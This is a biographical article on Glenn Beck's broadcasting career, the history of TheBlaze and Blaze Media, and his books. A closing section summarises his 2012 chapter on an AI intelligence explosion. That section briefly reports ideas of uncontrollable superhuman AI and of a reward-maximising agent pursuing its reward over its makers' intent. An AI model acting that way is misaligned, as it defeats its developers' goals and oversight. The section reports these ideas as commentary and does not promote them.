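# Glenn Beck's career: talk radio, cable television, Blaze Media and commentary on AI

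## Radio and cable television, 1982 to 2011

Glenn Beck (born 1964) is an American conservative broadcaster who founded TheBlaze, one of the two companies that merged into Blaze Media in 2018. As of December 2026 he hosts *The Glenn Beck Program*, a three-hour weekday radio show, and a podcast on BlazeTV, Blaze Media's video service. According to TV Insider's *Why Did Glenn Beck Leave Fox News?*, his television show ended in 2025. In January 2026 he launched The Torch, an app and history archive with an AI assistant.

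### Music radio

Beck spent about seventeen years playing pop records on the radio before he moved into talk radio. The journalist Alexander Zaitchik gives the most detailed account of that time. He interviewed Beck's former colleagues for a three-part series in 2009 and went on to write *Common Nonsense*, a critical book about Beck. Zaitchik dislikes Beck, as did several of the people he interviewed, which is a reason for caution about the more colorful anecdotes. The cities in his account match the biographies that Beck's later employers published.

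Salon's *The making of Glenn Beck* (2009), the first article in Zaitchik's series, dates Beck's first broadcast to 1977, when he was 13 and won an hour as guest DJ on a station in Mount Vernon, Washington. At 15 he was working weekends at KUBE in Seattle, whose managers had thought from his audition tape that he was older. KUBE's owner, First Media, also gave him his first two jobs after high school. He went to K-96, an easygoing station for adults in Provo, Utah, in late summer 1982, and to WPGC, a Top 40 (current hits) station serving Washington, D.C., in February 1983. A colleague at WPGC remembered that Beck never talked politics and teased a co-worker who did.

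Later in 1983 he took over the morning show at KZFM in Corpus Christi, Texas. The "zoo" format was then in fashion in morning radio, with a fast mix of skits, fake voices, pranks, spoof songs and short rants between records. Most stations used a whole cast, but Beck performed almost alone, trading lines with Clydie Clyde, a character he voiced in a Muppet-like croak.

In Salon's *Glenn Beck becomes damaged goods* (2009), Zaitchik describes a pattern in Beck's next three jobs. A station would hire him at a high salary to attract attention, and he would do so, usually without improving its ratings. WRKA in Louisville hired him in mid-1985 for $70,000 a year, fell from first to third in the mornings, and fired him at the end of 1986. In early 1987 he moved to KOY-FM in Phoenix, known on air as Y95, where he and his co-host Tim Hattrick competed aggressively with the market leader, KZZP. They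 once paid a sound technician $500 to play a Y95 promotion just as KZZP was about to introduce its own free concert. A former Y95 DJ also told Zaitchik that Beck had telephoned the wife of KZZP's morning host, live on air, and joked about her recent miscarriage. Houston's KRBE hired him in early 1989, reportedly for around $300,000, to compete with a nationally syndicated zoo host. KRBE also fired him, and he later called his time there the worst of his broadcasting career.

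In 1990 Beck started at WBSB in Baltimore with a new partner, Pat Gray, who still worked with him on his radio show two decades later. In their best-remembered stunt, they spent weeks advertising Magicland, an air-conditioned underground theme park that did not exist. On opening day they took calls from people who had driven out to find it. WBSB dropped both men after about a year, and in early 1992 they moved to KC101 in New Haven, Connecticut, a much smaller market.

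None of these shows was political, but Beck sometimes brought politics into them. On April 15, 1986, the morning after American planes bombed Libya, he opened his Louisville program with a prayer, played patriotic songs through the morning and told a caller that the raid had not gone far enough. In February 1989 he broadcast for a week from an aircraft carrier in the Mediterranean, with greetings from Bob Hope and Ronald Reagan. In New Haven he regularly attacked Connecticut's governor, Lowell Weicker. His work still consisted mainly of giveaways and novelty songs, but he was drawn to political commentary well before he had a job that let him pursue it.

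### Talk radio and syndication

Beck's interest in political talk eventually lost him his job at the music station KC101. By 1998, according to Zaitchik's *Glenn Beck rises again* (Salon, 2009), he was holding long political conversations with callers on a station marketed to teenagers, and his managers wanted him to stop. Clear Channel, which had bought KC101 soon after he arrived, offered him a weekday talk show on one of its AM stations if he went back to lighter material in the mornings, but the compromise didn't last. He signed with an agent who specialized in talk radio and got guest slots at WABC in New York, Rush Limbaugh's station. On his second WABC show, in August 1998, he told listeners that he didn't really consider himself a conservative. Zaitchik, who listened to the recording, found him inexperienced and badly informed. At the end of that year, KC101's manager told Beck that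 the station would not renew his contract.

A Clear Channel programming executive then passed his tapes to WFLA, a news and talk station in Tampa, Florida, which gave him a two-year contract. *The Glenn Beck Program* went on the air there at 3 p.m. on January 3, 2000.

Beck is usually said to have inherited a Tampa time slot ranked 18th and taken it to first within a year. A Townhall author biography gives this account, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Glenn Beck's ride to cable stardom* (2009) describes the climb without saying it took a year, and Next TV's *Glenn Beck Recalls Radio Days* puts it at eighteen months. The earliest version comes from his syndicator, Premiere Radio Networks (2001), which announced that he had dominated the ratings within a year and given WFLA its first number-one program ever. Premiere cited spring 2001 figures for adults and men aged 25 to 54, the group advertisers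 pay for, rather than the whole audience. His first place in that group is well attested, but the speed of the climb is a little less certain.

Premiere, which syndicated Beck's show to local stations, belonged to Clear Channel, as did KC101. Premiere had planned a national debut for January 2, 2002, but after the attacks of September 11 stations wanted live talk about the news, and some began carrying Beck early. He had 47 stations by the official launch, and he moved the show to WPHT in Philadelphia that month. Also in 2002, he founded Mercury Radio Arts, which he named after Orson Welles's Mercury Theatre. The company came to hold his broadcasting, publishing and live events, and later gave him a business of his own to go to when he fell out with a network.

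Beck's radio show steadily added stations. The Chronicle Telegram, an Ohio newspaper, reported in May 2005 that a local station had become the 185th to carry it, and the station's manager said politics was not Beck's primary focus. More than 200 stations carried the show by January 2006 and more than 280 by May 2008, when it also ran on satellite radio and had an estimated 6.5 million listeners. By May 2009 it was on 350 stations, and Premiere had signed Beck for five more years at $50 million, a figure given in Indy Week's *Glenn Beck*, an unfriendly opinion column.

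### CNN Headline News, 2006 to 2008

Beck's television career began on May 8, 2006, when his show first aired on CNN Headline News, CNN's sister channel. The channel had announced the show on January 17, with a start planned for April, according to TVWeek's *Radio's Beck to Join Headline News* (2006). Some accounts mistakenly give the announcement date as the start date. Adweek listed the show at 7 p.m., with repeats at 9 and midnight. Beck moved his radio show from Philadelphia to New York so that he could host both the radio and television shows.

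Headline News had nearly doubled its prime-time audience in 2005, to an average of 396,000, by replacing its half-hour news cycle with personalities in the evening. Ken Jautz, who ran the channel, wanted another personality. In the Los Angeles Times article *CNN Headline News adds talk radio's Beck to lineup*, he said that he had not set out to find a political show and that he expected "a conversation, not a confrontation." Critics doubted this, pointing out that Beck had mused on the radio about killing the filmmaker Michael Moore and had called people in New Orleans "scumbags" after Hurricane Katrina. Beck said the remarks were satire and had been taken out of context.

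Critics had a point about the direction of Beck's CNN show. In *On his CNN debut, Beck misrepresented study, mocked guest, made suggestive remarks*, Morlino (2006) objected to the first episode, in which Beck attacked a University of California study linking childhood personality to later politics. Morlino wrote for Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative broadcasters and has followed Beck closely ever since. In November 2006, Beck interviewed Keith Ellison, who had just become the first Muslim elected to Congress, and asked him for proof that he wasn't on the side of America's enemies. Beck later said it might be the most poorly worded question of all time.

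Beck became a commentator on ABC's *Good Morning America* in January 2007. In 2008 he interviewed the futurist Ray Kurzweil, an early sign of his interest in machine intelligence. His Headline News show ended immediately when he announced in October 2008 that he was leaving for Fox News. Broadcasting & Cable's *Glenn Beck Joining Fox News* reported that month that the show's viewership had risen more than 200 percent since its launch, a figure Fox News also used to promote him.

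### The Fox News show

*Glenn Beck* began on Fox News at 5 p.m. on January 19, 2009, the day before Barack Obama's inauguration. Fox News had promised an hour of guests and topics from politics, entertainment and business, but Beck himself filled most of it. A Philadelphia Inquirer reporter who sat in on a taping that May watched him pull faces, imitate politicians in character voices, talk very loudly, then jump up and go to a blackboard to work through some numbers. Asked what he was, Beck told the Inquirer he would settle for "entertainer." Zaitchik regards zoo radio as the key to Beck's later style, and the reporter's description supports that view.

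Beck almost immediately doubled the ratings of a time slot that cable channels had never expected much from. According to Reason's *Glenn Beck's Experimental Melodrama*, his audience first passed 3 million during his campaign against Van Jones, a White House adviser on green jobs. Jones resigned in September 2009 after Beck publicized, among other things, Jones's signature on a petition suggesting that Bush administration officials might have deliberately allowed the September 11 attacks. Beck's audience peaked at more than 3 million viewers a day, according to Michigan Public's *Smaller audience, bigger payoff for Glenn Beck* (2012). It averaged 2.7 million in the first three months of 2010.

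Beck also used the blackboard to present conspiracy theories. He would chart links between Obama's officials, unions, community organizers and foundations, and describe them as parts of a single plan. He often cited the "Cloward-Piven strategy," named after two scholars who in 1966 had proposed enrolling so many eligible people in welfare that Congress would have to replace it with a guaranteed income. Beck told viewers that Obama's circle was using the idea to collapse the economy on purpose. In November 2010 he devoted three programs, titled "The Puppet Master?", to George Soros, the financier and donor to liberal causes. He claimed that Soros had helped topple foreign governments and was now targeting the United States. Beck's evidence consisted of grants, acquaintances and old articles, which showed that people on the left knew and funded one another but fell far short of showing a plot.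 Jewish organizations objected to the Soros programs. One of them, the Jewish Funds for Justice, had already started a petition for Beck's dismissal over his use of Nazi and Holocaust language against opponents.

#### The advertiser boycott

On July 28, 2009, Beck said on the Fox morning show *Fox & Friends* that Obama had "a deep-seated hatred for white people" and called him a racist. No other remark did Beck as much commercial damage. The civil rights group Color of Change began asking companies to pull their advertising. Goodman and Moynihan, in *Van Jones and the Boycott of Glenn Beck*, noted that Van Jones had co-founded the group and that Beck's attacks on him came as the boycott grew.

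Counts of the advertisers Beck's show lost vary by date and source. Media Matters' *Beck Ad Boycott Purportedly Costs Fox News Nearly $600k Per Week* (2009) counted 62 companies by early September 2009. Color of Change later announced 80. The best figure for the whole period is from the Associated Press, which was reporting by April 2011 that more than 400 Fox advertisers had told the network to keep their commercials off the show.

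It is harder to tell whether Fox lost money. A spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that the advertisers had only moved to other Fox programs, so the network had lost no revenue. In May 2010 an analyst asked Rupert Murdoch, whose News Corp. owned Fox, how long he would go on subsidizing Beck, and Murdoch denied that he was (Los Angeles Times, *News Corp.'s Murdoch defends Fox News' Glenn Beck*, 2010). But a network can keep its advertisers and still be unable to sell one hour at a decent price. Carusone, in *Fox News Rebukes Glenn Beck, Reminds Him About Advertiser Losses*, cited industry data in which the same commercial cost three to six times as much on comparable Fox shows. Carusone had been active in the boycott and had good reason to want it to succeed, but his figures fit with the gold sellers and house advertisements that filled Beck's breaks.

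#### Restoring Honor

On August 28, 2010, Beck held the Restoring Honor rally at the Lincoln Memorial in Washington. Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, was among the speakers. Beck had predicted a crowd of at least 100,000, according to CBS News' *Glenn Beck Rally Attracts Estimated 87,000* (2010). Afterwards he claimed that at least 500,000 people had attended.

AirPhotosLive.com, a company hired by CBS, estimated that 87,000 people attended Beck's "Restoring Honor" rally, with a margin of error of 9,000. According to CBS News' *Glenn Beck "Restoring Honor" Rally Crowd Estimate Explained*, the company photographed the crowd at noon from a tethered balloon, which it could lower to see people under the trees. It then laid a grid over the pictures and estimated the density of each square. Stephen Doig, a journalism professor working separately from the same images, estimated 80,000.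 He had used the same approach for Obama's inauguration, where his estimate of 800,000 annoyed Obama's supporters. Beck relied on a photograph taken from the top of the Washington Monument, which the company's president explained was misleading because a low angle hides the gaps between people's blankets. No comparable count supports the figure of 500,000.

### The books

Beck also published books throughout this period, and his broadcasts helped sell them. *The Real America* (2003) was part memoir and part manifesto. His first best seller was *An Inconvenient Book* (November 2007), which reached number one on the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list. In the book, whose title he chose to mock Al Gore's film about climate change, Beck argues with many jokes that the fashionable solutions to problems from global warming to poverty do more harm than good. *The Christmas Sweater* (2008),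 a sentimental novel, reached number one on the fiction list.

Beck's books became angrier after Obama took office. *Glenn Beck's Common Sense* (June 2009), which takes its title from Thomas Paine's 1776 pamphlet, reached number one in paperback nonfiction. It argues that politicians of both parties have run up debts and taken powers the Constitution never gave them, and that citizens should resist peacefully. *Arguing with Idiots* (September 2009) reached number one in hardcover nonfiction. It stages debates with an imaginary liberal on topics such as guns, schools and health care, and gives conservatives replies to use.

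*The Overton Window* (June 2010), another number one in fiction, is a thriller about a public relations man who discovers a plot to use a staged terrorist attack to remake the country. The title is a policy analyst's term for the range of ideas the public will accept, and the novel argues that people in power can shift that range by manufacturing a crisis. *Broke* (October 2010), also a best seller, is a history of the national debt. It blames a century of progressive government under both parties and calls for sharp limits on federal spending. *The Original Argument* (June 2011) put essays from the *Federalist Papers* into modern English.

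### Leaving Fox

Beck's books, his rallies and TheBlaze, the news site he launched in August 2010, had begun to irritate Roger Ailes, the chairman of Fox News. Media Matters' *Fox News vs. Glenn Beck* quotes Mark Leibovich's report in the *New York Times Magazine* that Ailes had complained about Beck promoting his own ventures on Fox's time. After the rally, Ailes told associates that if Beck had still been at Headline News, 30 people would have turned up.

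The audience was also shrinking, from an average of 2.7 million in the first three months of 2010 to just under 2 million in the same months of 2011, and the fall was steeper among the younger viewers advertisers wanted (Bauder, *Glenn Beck's Fox show ending*, 2011). Just under 2 million was still a strong audience for 5 p.m. By the time Ailes called Beck to his office on March 28, Beck had already told him he no longer wanted to do cable news, according to Sherman's *Elephant in Green Room* (2011). On April 6 Fox and Mercury Radio Arts announced that Beck would "transition off of his daily program."

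Beck and Ailes gave the Associated Press a joint interview. Beck said he had gone to Ailes in January to talk about working together without a daily show, and he wondered how many times he could tell the Soros story. Ailes agreed that Beck had told his story about America's troubles as well as anyone could, but doubted that he could just keep telling it. Ailes said half the headlines reported that Beck had been canceled and the other half that he was quitting, and "we're pretty happy with both of them." He also played down the boycott's financial effect. Ailes was blunter in an interview a couple of months later, which Mediaite's *Roger Ailes Talks Palin, Weiner, And Explains Why Glenn Beck Is Out* picked up. He said, "His goals were different from our goals," and added that he needed people focused on a daily television show.

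Beck and Fox were less friendly outside the joint interview. In a *New York Times* article excerpted by Media Matters (2011), Beck's supporters said Fox had constantly sniped at him and planted stories about his ratings. In April 2013, Beck told an audience at New York University that he had feared he would not leave with his "soul intact" if he stayed, and that Ailes had refused to believe he would go. A Fox spokesperson replied that Beck had been trying to save his ass and that advertisers had fled his show. Mediaite covered the exchange in *Fox News Fires Back At Glenn Beck Saying He Left TV*.

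That reply seems to conflict with Fox's claim from 2009 to 2011 that the boycott cost it nothing. Beck's version leaves out the lost advertisers and falling audience. By the spring of 2011, both sides probably wanted to end the arrangement. Fox was struggling to sell advertising for the hour, and Beck was using it to build his own company. He did his last Fox show live on June 30, 2011, and told viewers that it had "become a movement." He then went straight from the set to an interview on GBTV, the subscription internet network he was about to launch.

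## TheBlaze and Blaze Media, 2010 to 2025

Beck started TheBlaze as a news site while he was at Fox News. After he left, he built a subscription video network around his own show and later renamed it TheBlaze too. The company grew quickly until about 2014, then lost staff, readers and cable carriage over the next three years. In December 2018 it merged with CRTV (Conservative Review Television), a competing subscription network, to form Blaze Media.

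### The news site and GBTV

TheBlaze.com went live on the evening of Monday, August 30, 2010, two days after the Restoring Honor rally. TheWrap's *Glenn Beck Launches New Website TheBlaze.com* described the homepage that night, and Vator's *Glenn Beck launches news and opinion site* (2010), published the next day, also put the launch on Monday night. Some accounts give August 26 and others August 31, but the later date is probably just the day most outlets wrote about it.

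In an opening letter, Beck complained that mainstream outlets distorted facts to fit their agendas, and said his team had built TheBlaze in two months. Its editor, Scott Baker, had co-founded Breitbart.tv, a conservative video site. TheBlaze ran plenty of articles about Beck, but it sometimes criticized fellow conservatives. In 2011 Baker surprised many conservatives by showing that the activist James O'Keefe had posted misleading footage from an undercover sting on NPR, as Michigan Public recounted.

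Beck announced GBTV on June 7, 2011, three weeks before his last Fox show. Viewers could pay $4.95 a month for his program alone or $9.95 for everything on the network, and GBTV would also sell advertising. Few people then paid for online-only channels, and watching GBTV on a television required a set-top box or a games console. "I think we might be a little early," Beck said in an interview excerpted in TheBlaze's *‘GBTV Is the Future’* (2011). His new two-hour show began at 5 p.m. on September 12, 2011.

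Beck streamed his shows through MLB Advanced Media, the technology company Major League Baseball had set up to put its games online, instead of building his own system. Roberts (2011) noted in *MLB.com is gearing up for next season* that the company also handled almost all of the online video for the sports channel ESPN3. Fifteen years after the launch, in Barrett Media's *Glenn Beck Reflects on Leaving Fox News to Launch Blaze Media*, Beck said he had told his staff to make the shows look as good as NBC's so that people would take them seriously on a phone. He also said he had spent millions of dollars of his own money.

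### Subscribers and revenue

GBTV signed up subscribers quickly at first. In a Wall Street Journal article that TheBlaze (2011) excerpted on launch day, people close to the network said it had grown from 80,000 subscribers in June to more than 230,000 before Beck's show started. They expected more than $20 million in revenue in the first year. Rich Greenfield, an analyst at BTIG Research, thought subscriptions alone were already worth $27 million a year, which is roughly what 230,000 people would pay if all of them bought the $9.95 service. He could imagine more than a million subscribers eventually.

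By March 2012 the network had more than 300,000 subscribers and expected at least $40 million in revenue that year. *Glenn Beck's web TV network now has more than 300,000 subscribers* (Frommer, 2012) excerpts a Wall Street Journal article that attributes both figures to an unnamed person close to the company. Betsy Morgan, one of the company's presidents, later gave similar numbers on the record. None of these reports mentions an outside auditor.

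GBTV's $40 million in revenue works out to about $133 a year for each of its 300,000 subscribers, more than any of them paid in fees. The full service cost $9.95 a month ($119.40 a year), or $99.95 for people who paid annually. If all 300,000 had bought it, fees would have brought in between $30 million and $36 million. At least $4 million therefore had to come from advertising and other sales, and the true amount was probably a good deal higher because GBTV had also sold a cheaper plan.

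Beck's Fox show averaged about 2.2 million viewers a day over its 27 months, so even if every GBTV subscriber had watched every day, his new audience would have been about one-seventh as large. But Fox had paid him $2.5 million a year, or a little over a dollar per daily viewer, and now he owned the network. This comparison overstates GBTV's advantage, because the network had to pay for studios, staff and streaming out of its revenue, but it explains why Beck could lose most of his audience and still consider the move a success. He also still had his radio income, and in 2012 he signed a new contract that reportedly doubled his radio pay to $100 million over five years.

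Subscriptions then stopped growing. The company still reported 300,000 subscribers in September 2012, and said it had been spending less on marketing and more on programs to prepare for cable and satellite.

### A new name, cable and radio

On June 18, 2012, Mercury Radio Arts combined GBTV, the news site and an online shop into one company called TheBlaze. Beck told CNN he had never liked the name GBTV, which he thought a little egocentric. According to the press release that Adweek printed, the site had more than 7 million visitors a month and more than 25 journalists, and the video network produced over 34 hours of original programming a week. Its programs included a nightly news program, a comedy news show, a reality series called *Independence USA* and a children's program, *Liberty Treehouse*.

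Beck returned to conventional television on September 12, 2012, when the satellite company Dish Network began carrying TheBlaze, exactly a year after GBTV launched. Dish included it in one of its larger packages and also sold it separately for $5 a month, about half the price of the full online service. The New York Times wrote in *Beck Takes His Conservative Internet Shows to the Dish Network* (2012) that the network would now depend more on advertising and less on subscribers. Chris Balfe, who ran Mercury for Beck, told the paper that he wanted to reach all of America's roughly 100 million cable and satellite households.

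TheBlaze also started an online radio network that month, free to listeners and available on Clear Channel's iHeartRadio. It was fairly cheap to run because half of its ten-hour daily schedule was Beck's existing radio show and audio from television programs. The main newcomer was Jay Severin, a talk host from Boston and New York, who got three hours every afternoon.

The number of providers carrying TheBlaze grew steadily for a while. Cablevision, which had over three million subscribers around New York, added the channel to some of its packages in late May 2013. It was the second large company to carry TheBlaze, after Dish, and the other ten operators were small independents. Verizon FiOS followed. By the time the cable company Suddenlink signed up, TheBlaze counted 77 television providers, according to Fox News' *Suddenlink launches Glenn Beck's TheBlaze after removing Viacom outlets*.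 Most were small, and in January 2016 the channel reached an estimated 13 million households, far short of Balfe's 100 million.

### Decline, 2014 to 2017

Four people ran TheBlaze between late 2014 and early 2017. Balfe, who had worked with Beck for more than a decade, left abruptly in December 2014 along with the head of programming, Joel Cheatwood. Morgan took over and stayed six months. Kraig Kitchin, a co-founder of Premiere, Beck's radio syndicator, filled in from June 2015 until January 2016. Stewart Padveen, a digital entrepreneur, succeeded him with the title of president, though most accounts count him as the fourth chief executive. Padveen resigned in February 2017, and Beck took the job himself that May.

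Much of what is known about this period comes from Lloyd Grove of The Daily Beast, who relied heavily on unnamed current and former employees. They mostly blamed Jonathan Schreiber, an admirer of Beck's who joined in 2014 and became president of Mercury in April 2015. They said he interfered constantly in TheBlaze's staffing and content, and that Kitchin quit because of it. Their claims about Schreiber deserve some caution because they had lost a power struggle with him and may be biased.

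*Head of Glenn Beck’s Media Empire Quits as The Blaze Burns Down* (The Daily Beast, 2016) cites data from Quantcast, a company that measures web traffic, showing that visitors to TheBlaze.com fell from 29 million in November 2014 to 16.4 million a year later. Traffic to Beck's personal site fell even faster, from 4.4 million to 1.4 million. TheBlaze was also renting a mostly empty office in midtown Manhattan for an estimated $2 million a year. Beck told his staff in February 2015 that the company's $3 million debt was too high, and later described it as having been "swimming in debt." Padveen insisted that 2015 had been profitable.

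TheBlaze laid off about 40 people in April 2016. Adweek, citing the Daily Beast, reported that the cuts were meant to satisfy the conditions of a bank loan. Cablevision dropped the channel on August 31, though viewers around New York could still get it from Dish or Verizon FiOS. That October, HuffPost reported that the news site's editorial staff had fallen from 25 to six. In TheWrap's *TheBlaze President Blasts HuffPost as ‘Tabloid Version of Yelp’ (Exclusive)*, Padveen called the article smear journalism and said that the staff had fallen from 18 to nine and that TheBlaze had 139 employees in total.

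Beck announced the largest cut on August 31, 2017, laying off just over 20 percent of the combined staff of Mercury and TheBlaze, mostly at TheBlaze. He didn't give a number. Estimates at the time ranged from about 50 people to nearly 60, and Grove later wrote in *President of Glenn Beck's Crumbling Media Empire Gets the Boot* that it was more than 60. That figure is hard to reconcile with Beck's percentage. Sixty people would be 20 percent of a staff of 300, and The Washington Times (2017) reported that the payroll was about that size before the troubles began. Either fewer people lost their jobs or the share was larger than Beck said, perhaps closer to 30 percent.

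In his announcement, Beck recalled winning an award for disruptive innovation at the Tribeca Film Festival in 2013 and said he doubted he would make the top 100 now. Schreiber left less than two months later, reportedly on Beck's orders. He wrote a long essay blaming the company's problems on a general decline in conservative media's popularity.

Schreiber's explanation is doubtful, because other conservative outlets were doing well. Salon's *Glenn Beck’s The Blaze lays off dozens of employees* (2017) contrasted the layoffs with the boom in conservative media after Donald Trump's election. Beck had opposed Trump in 2016, though he later came to support him. His opposition may have made a recovery harder, but it can't have started the decline, because Balfe had left, the debts had built up and the site had lost nearly half its visitors before anyone voted in the 2016 primaries.

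### The merger with CRTV

By 2018 Beck was looking for a partner. TheBlaze had lost two of its best-known hosts, Dana Loesch and Tomi Lahren. Lahren's departure followed a public quarrel with Beck over her support for abortion rights. Talks with The Daily Wire, the conservative site co-founded by Ben Shapiro, ended without a deal, and in June there were reports of more staff cuts.

CRTV had also sold subscriptions to shows by conservative hosts since 2016. It had grown out of Conservative Review, a website founded in 2014. Its best-known host was Mark Levin, who had worked in the Reagan administration and also hosted a talk-radio show and a weekend program on Fox News. CRTV and TheBlaze announced their merger on December 3, 2018. Subscribers to either service immediately got the programs of both, more than 30 shows in all.

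Beck had given the story to the trade press the day before. The Hollywood Reporter's *TheBlaze and CRTV Merge to Create Conservative Media Powerhouse (Exclusive)* presented the merger as Beck and Levin teaming up, with headquarters at Beck's studios in Dallas. Levin objected on Twitter, posting a correction from CRTV that read in part, "Mark Levin and Glenn Beck did not merge. CRTV and TheBlaze merged." He added that the principals of the two companies had made the decision and that the headquarters would not be in Dallas. Levin had no management role at CRTV and would have none in the new company, so his correction was accurate on the main point. Beck was nearly right about the headquarters, because Blaze Media is based in Irving, the Dallas suburb where TheBlaze already had its studios.

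The companies did not disclose financial terms. Beck called it a merger "when neither of us needs it" and said TheBlaze had been profitable for about twelve months after some years of losses. Former associates gave a different account in The Daily Beast's *Glenn Beck Gets Bailed Out by Right-Wing Nutjob Mark Levin*. One said Beck was effectively handing control to CRTV, and another said "It was either this or shut down." The article is openly hostile and the speakers are anonymous, but two years of layoffs and a failed attempt to join The Daily Wire make it hard to believe that Beck didn't need a deal.

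In the announcement, the companies claimed to reach 165 million people a month across television, websites and social media, which would have been about half the population of the United States. They didn't explain how they calculated this figure, and such totals usually count the same person once on each platform. In a company profile revised in June 2026, Blaze Media (2018) claimed 64 million a month, well under half the earlier figure.

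Two of CRTV's hosts left within a week. Michelle Malkin, a columnist and commentator, thanked her colleagues on Twitter and said she would not continue with the company. The other, Gavin McInnes, had co-founded Vice Media and then the Proud Boys, a far-right group known for street violence. Gaston Mooney, who had been CRTV's president, first defended him as "a comedian and provocateur," but days later Blaze Media announced that it no longer had a relationship with him and gave no reason. At the end of the month, Verizon Fios dropped the channel.

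### Ownership and management

At first, Mooney and Tyler Cardon, the former president of TheBlaze, ran Blaze Media as co-presidents. Cardon has since become chief executive. Beck kept his shows but has had no publicly announced role in day-to-day management.

Blaze Media's ownership is less clear. Before the merger, Beck held a majority of both Mercury and TheBlaze, while Balfe and Cheatwood had kept minority stakes in TheBlaze after leaving. CRTV had its own investors, and TheWrap's *Glenn Beck’s TheBlaze and Mark Levin’s CRTV Join Forces in New Merger* named Cary Katz, a Las Vegas billionaire, as one of the main ones. Some reference works list Mercury Radio Arts as the owner of Blaze Media, which would make it Beck's company. The merger announcement doesn't support this, and it would be strange after what Beck and Levin called a merger of equals. Beck most likely kept a share, but the companies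 didn't say how large.

The merger is also why Beck is often called a "co-founder" of Blaze Media. He founded TheBlaze, but Blaze Media was formed in 2018 from two companies, only one of them his. Even Media Matters, which is usually critical of him, uses the title. In late 2025, as his television show was ending and he was preparing to launch The Torch, he told his audience that his part of TheBlaze's mission was complete.

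### Books, 2012 to 2020

Beck kept publishing about a book a year, often more, throughout this period. *Cowards* (June 2012) is a collection of essays on subjects he thought politicians and journalists avoided. *Agenda 21* (November 2012), a novel written with Harriet Parke, takes its name from a non-binding 1992 United Nations plan for sustainable development. In the novel, the plan has led to a dictatorship that assigns people their homes and partners and takes away their children. A sequel, *Agenda 21: Into the Shadows*, followed in January 2015. *The Eye of Moloch* (June 2013) continues the story of *The Overton Window*.

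*Control* (April 2013) came out four and a half months after the school shooting at Sandy Hook, Connecticut, and about two weeks after the Senate voted down the main gun-control proposals that followed the shooting. The book lists arguments for gun control and answers them one at a time. *Conform* (May 2014) takes the same approach to public education and the Common Core, shared school standards that many conservatives opposed. Beck also wrote two books of stories from American history, *Miracles and Massacres* (2013) and *Dreamers and Deceivers* (2014). *It IS About Islam* (August 2015) argues that the violence of groups such as the Islamic State is rooted in Islamic teaching.

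*Liars* (August 2016) repeats Beck's claim from his Fox years that progressives have gained power for a century by frightening people. *Addicted to Outrage* (September 2018) is milder and compares political anger to his own addiction. *Arguing with Socialists* (April 2020) returns to the illustrated question-and-answer style of *Arguing with Idiots* to give readers replies to the case for socialism.

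## How AI entered the program, 2008 to 2022

Beck was talking about superhuman machines on national television in 2008, fourteen years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His 2012 book *Cowards* said that machines smarter than people could be the best thing ever to happen, but by January 2018 he was telling radio listeners that such machines might mean the end of humans.

### An early camera and Ray Kurzweil

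Beck says his interest in new technology goes back to his years in music radio. He told Barrett Media that in 1997, when he had a local show in Connecticut, he wanted a camera in the studio so that people could watch him on the website. He thinks about five people did, because the video kept stopping to buffer. He was recalling events from almost thirty years earlier, but the story is consistent with his later decision to start an internet television network when few people could easily watch one.

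Beck's first well-documented broadcast on machine intelligence was an interview with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil on his CNN Headline News show on May 30, 2008. Beck told viewers he had been trying to book Kurzweil for ten years. Kurzweil demonstrated a cell phone that photographed a printed page and read it aloud for blind users, a task for which his first reading machine, in 1976, had been the size of a washing machine. Kurzweil used such examples to explain his main idea, that information technology improves exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, while people expect it to improve in equal steps.

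Beck asked about energy, health, terrorism and the merging of technology with the human body. Kurzweil's most specific forecasts were about solar power. According to a viewer's notes, *Ray Kurzweil predictions*, he said that sun and wind supplied 1 percent of the world's energy needs and that this share was doubling every two years. Seven doublings turn 1 percent into more than 100, so renewables could meet all demand in 14 years, by 2022. Growth slowed as the industry got bigger, and fossil fuels still supplied most of the world's energy that year. Kurzweil's AI forecasts also depend on doubling continuing for decades, though computing had a much longer record of it.

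Beck was impressed anyway. When he had Kurzweil on again in 2012, he said they met about every five years and that each time more of Kurzweil's predictions seemed to be coming true.

### The AI chapter in *Cowards*

The last chapter of *Cowards* (June 2012) is called "Adapt or Die: The Coming Intelligence Explosion." That month, a post titled *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers* included a long excerpt from the chapter on LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking where many members worried about AI.

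"SI" was the Singularity Institute, a California nonprofit that studied how to make superhuman AI safe and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post lists six works that the chapter cites, all by people in or close to the institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute and started LessWrong, wrote one on AI as both a danger and a help in global catastrophes. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, wrote or co-wrote three. Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value", the most technical of the six, argues that an agent trained to maximize a reward would pursue the reward instead of what its makers wanted, and proposes machines that learn human values. The sixth is Michael Anissimov's essay on the benefits of a successful singularity.

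The chapter takes the word "singularity" from Kurzweil, who uses it for a period, beginning in 2045, when technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. It calls this definition rather vague and prefers an older idea, the intelligence explosion, in which an AI that is better than people at designing AI improves itself. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, until it is smarter than all of humanity together. The chapter cites several forecasts, including those of the philosopher David Chalmers, who gave an intelligence explosion a 50 percent chance by 2100, and Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, who expected one around the middle of the century.

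The chapter also repeats the claim that 78 percent of Kurzweil's 147 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and another 8 percent roughly correct, without mentioning that Kurzweil graded them himself.

A sidebar on loss of control warns that people could no more negotiate with such machines than chimpanzees can with people, and that no kind of AI anyone then knew how to build would want what humans want. It criticizes the world for spending more on lipstick research than on this problem. The main text is far more cheerful and looks forward to cures for cancer, an end to poverty and backup copies of people's minds. It says "the machines won't be the problem; humans will be," and directs its criticism at politicians, regulators and executives who might hold progress back.

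The chapter also contains Beck's most direct discussion of work. His examples are record stores and booksellers that the internet had already ruined. He predicts that the way people do their jobs could change from four to fifty times in a lifetime, and that more people will succeed, but for less time. He writes that people who can't adapt "will be left behind," and proposes nothing to help them apart from advice to become more well-rounded.

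LessWrong's readers were astonished, and one asked for confirmation that the text wasn't a hoax. Another called it the best mainstream account of the institute's ideas so far. Several doubted that Beck had read the papers, since he was open about using ghostwriters, and suggested that he had approved the chapter because he liked Kurzweil. That is plausible, because on television over the following winter Beck drew mainly on Kurzweil and worried about how people would use technology, while the chapter's most technical passage is about giving a machine the right goals.

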